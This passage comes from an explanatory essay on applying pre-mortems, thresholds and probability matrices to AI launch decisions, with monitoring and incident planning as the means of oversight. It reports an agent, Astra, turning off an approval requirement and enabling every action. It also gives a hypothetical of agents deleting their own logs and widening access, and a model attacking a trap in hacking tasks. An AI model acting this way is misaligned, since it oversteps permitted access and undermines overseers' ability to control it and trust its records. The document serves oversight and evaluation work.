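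A team can name its problems and still keep its plan, as the game developers did, so the company should give each serious item an owner, a date and, where possible, a trial. To test the weekend alerts, for example, someone could set off a false alarm on a Sunday and time the response. Collins recommends returning to the list throughout a project, which is especially useful here because an item that didn't matter for one model may matter for the next.

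### Stopping signs from a What if? exercise

"Serious concerns" is too vague to stop anything, so the company needs indicators with thresholds that it writes down in advance.

In a What if? exercise, a team might assume that it is May and the company has just learned that agents have been deleting entries from their own activity logs for five weeks. The team then works backwards and concludes that nobody compared the logs with a second copy, and that a person or another agent must have widened the agents' access so that they could edit the logs. OpenAI saw a mild version of an agent widening access when it replayed past tasks. A user asked Astra to set up a program that would check and fix code every hour, and Astra switched on every available action for the program and turned off the approval requirement.

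Each step suggests a sign that staff could watch for, and the team then adds a threshold and a response.

| Sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agents work without a monitor | Any run, for more than 15 minutes | Pause that run |
| An agent widens its own access or another agent's | Once, without approval | Withdraw the access and review all recent changes |
| The logs differ from the second copy | One unexplained difference | Stop all agents and preserve the records |
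| The monitor raises serious flags | 13 in a week of 10,000 tasks | Limit agents to reading files until staff have reviewed the flags |

The last threshold, 13 flags in a week, is calculated from OpenAI's replay, in which Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks (about 6 per 10,000) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (about 13 per 10,000). Suppose the company's replay gave Astra's rate for its new model and Sol's rate for its old one. If the new model behaves in real use as it did in the replay, it would reach 13 flags by chance in about one week in 80. If it is no better than the old model, it would reach 13 in more than half of all weeks. The threshold would therefore cause few needless pauses and would usually reveal within two or three weeks that the new model is no better. Flags in real use may not match the replay, so the company should revisit the threshold after a month, but before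 it sees a week that reaches it.

Before the exercise, the team should write down its estimate of the chance of such a failure, because working through the story may raise that estimate.

Someone also needs the authority to act on the signs without asking the person responsible for the launch date. A sign that triggers a pause and then a meeting is a much stronger safeguard than one that triggers only a meeting.

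### Preparing for a failure

High-impact/low-probability analysis suits the last part of the plan because it focuses mainly on consequences. The company takes one event, such as an agent breaking into a customer's systems, and works through what would follow. In the first hour, staff need to know which agents to stop and whether stopping them would interrupt anything customers rely on. By the end of the day, they need records that the agent couldn't have altered. Within a week, they must tell the customer what the agent took, and they may need to go back to an older model.

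Most of this has to be arranged before the failure begins, including a record that agents cannot edit and an older model that still works with the company's software.

The company can decide whether such precautions are worth the money by asking how likely a failure would have to be to justify them. Suppose that secure records cost $200,000 a year and would save $20 million in investigation and compensation after a break-in. They are worth paying for if the chance of a break-in is above 1% a year. Experts who put the chance at 3% and 30% would both pay for the records, despite their disagreement.

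### The missing base rates

The starting probabilities in the matrix were invented, and a real company would have little more evidence for its own, because no developer has a long record of models whose true tendencies it later learned. This is the most serious objection to putting numbers in the matrix. The company can partly address it by trying several starting probabilities for one hypothesis, each time splitting the remainder equally among the other three.

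| Starting probability that the model would not misbehave | After the clean result | After misbehaviour in the realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4% | 9.8% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 27.5% |
| 97% | 97.0% | 84.0% |

The clean result barely changes the probability that the model is well behaved, whatever probability the company starts with, so the company can rely on that conclusion without settling the base rate. The conclusion after the second test does depend on the base rate. Someone who started out 97% sure that the model was well behaved would still think it probably was, but the chance that it isn't would have risen from 3% to 16%, which may be enough to delay a launch.

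Base rates do exist for smaller events, such as serious flags, lapses in monitoring and agents that reach the internet when they shouldn't. Staff could forecast these every month and score the results, much as Stebbins and colleagues propose for intelligence analysts. A bad score would be a reason to give someone's starting probabilities less weight, though a good score on small events would not prove that they can judge a catastrophe.

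### Developers with a stake in the answer

Much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A company that wants to release a model could get the answer it prefers without falsifying anything. It could start with a 97% probability that the model is well behaved, citing earlier models that caused no trouble, and put the chance that a harmless model misbehaves in the realistic test at 20%, citing the study of misread tests. Each choice is defensible, but together they would leave the company about 95% sure that the model is well behaved even after it misbehaved in the test.

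The remedy is to settle the numbers before anyone sees the result. Several people inside and outside the company could each write down their own numbers, and the company could publish the range as well as the average. If an outsider's final figure is 28% and the company's is 95%, readers can see which cells they disagree about. Outsiders should also add their own hypotheses, since a stake in the answer can affect which explanations people think of.

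Outsiders can do this only with enough time and access. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning on only two of its three days, and it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it couldn't read the reasoning of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. With a fixed contract or a commission from a regulator, outsiders wouldn't have to worry about being invited back, as the METR investigators did. A list of what the company refused to show would help readers judge the rest.

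### Analysis that gives false assurance

A completed matrix and a long list of risks make a plan look tested even if nothing in it changed, and they can reassure a safety team much as answering a devil's advocate can. This false reassurance is more dangerous for AI than for most forecasts because success and failure look the same for a long time. A model with hidden harmful tendencies and a model with none can both run for months without visible problems.

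In one set of hacking tasks, Astra never attacked the trap, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its account of the tests' limits and cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A plan could follow this precedent by including a similar caution beside every clean result and stating what result would have led the company to delay. If no result would have led to a delay, the test played no part in the decision.

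A company can also estimate how much its exercises miss. Suppose it plants ten weaknesses in a copy of the plan, such as a monitor that doesn't cover one group of machines, and gives the copy to a team that doesn't know which ones they are. The team finds six of the ten, along with twelve real weaknesses that nobody had planted. If real weaknesses are as easy to find as planted ones, the twelve are about 60% of the total, so there are about 20 and the team has missed eight. But somebody had already thought of the planted weaknesses, so the team has probably missed more than eight real ones. The company could test whether a pre-mortem helps by giving the same copy to some teams that use one and others that do an ordinary review.
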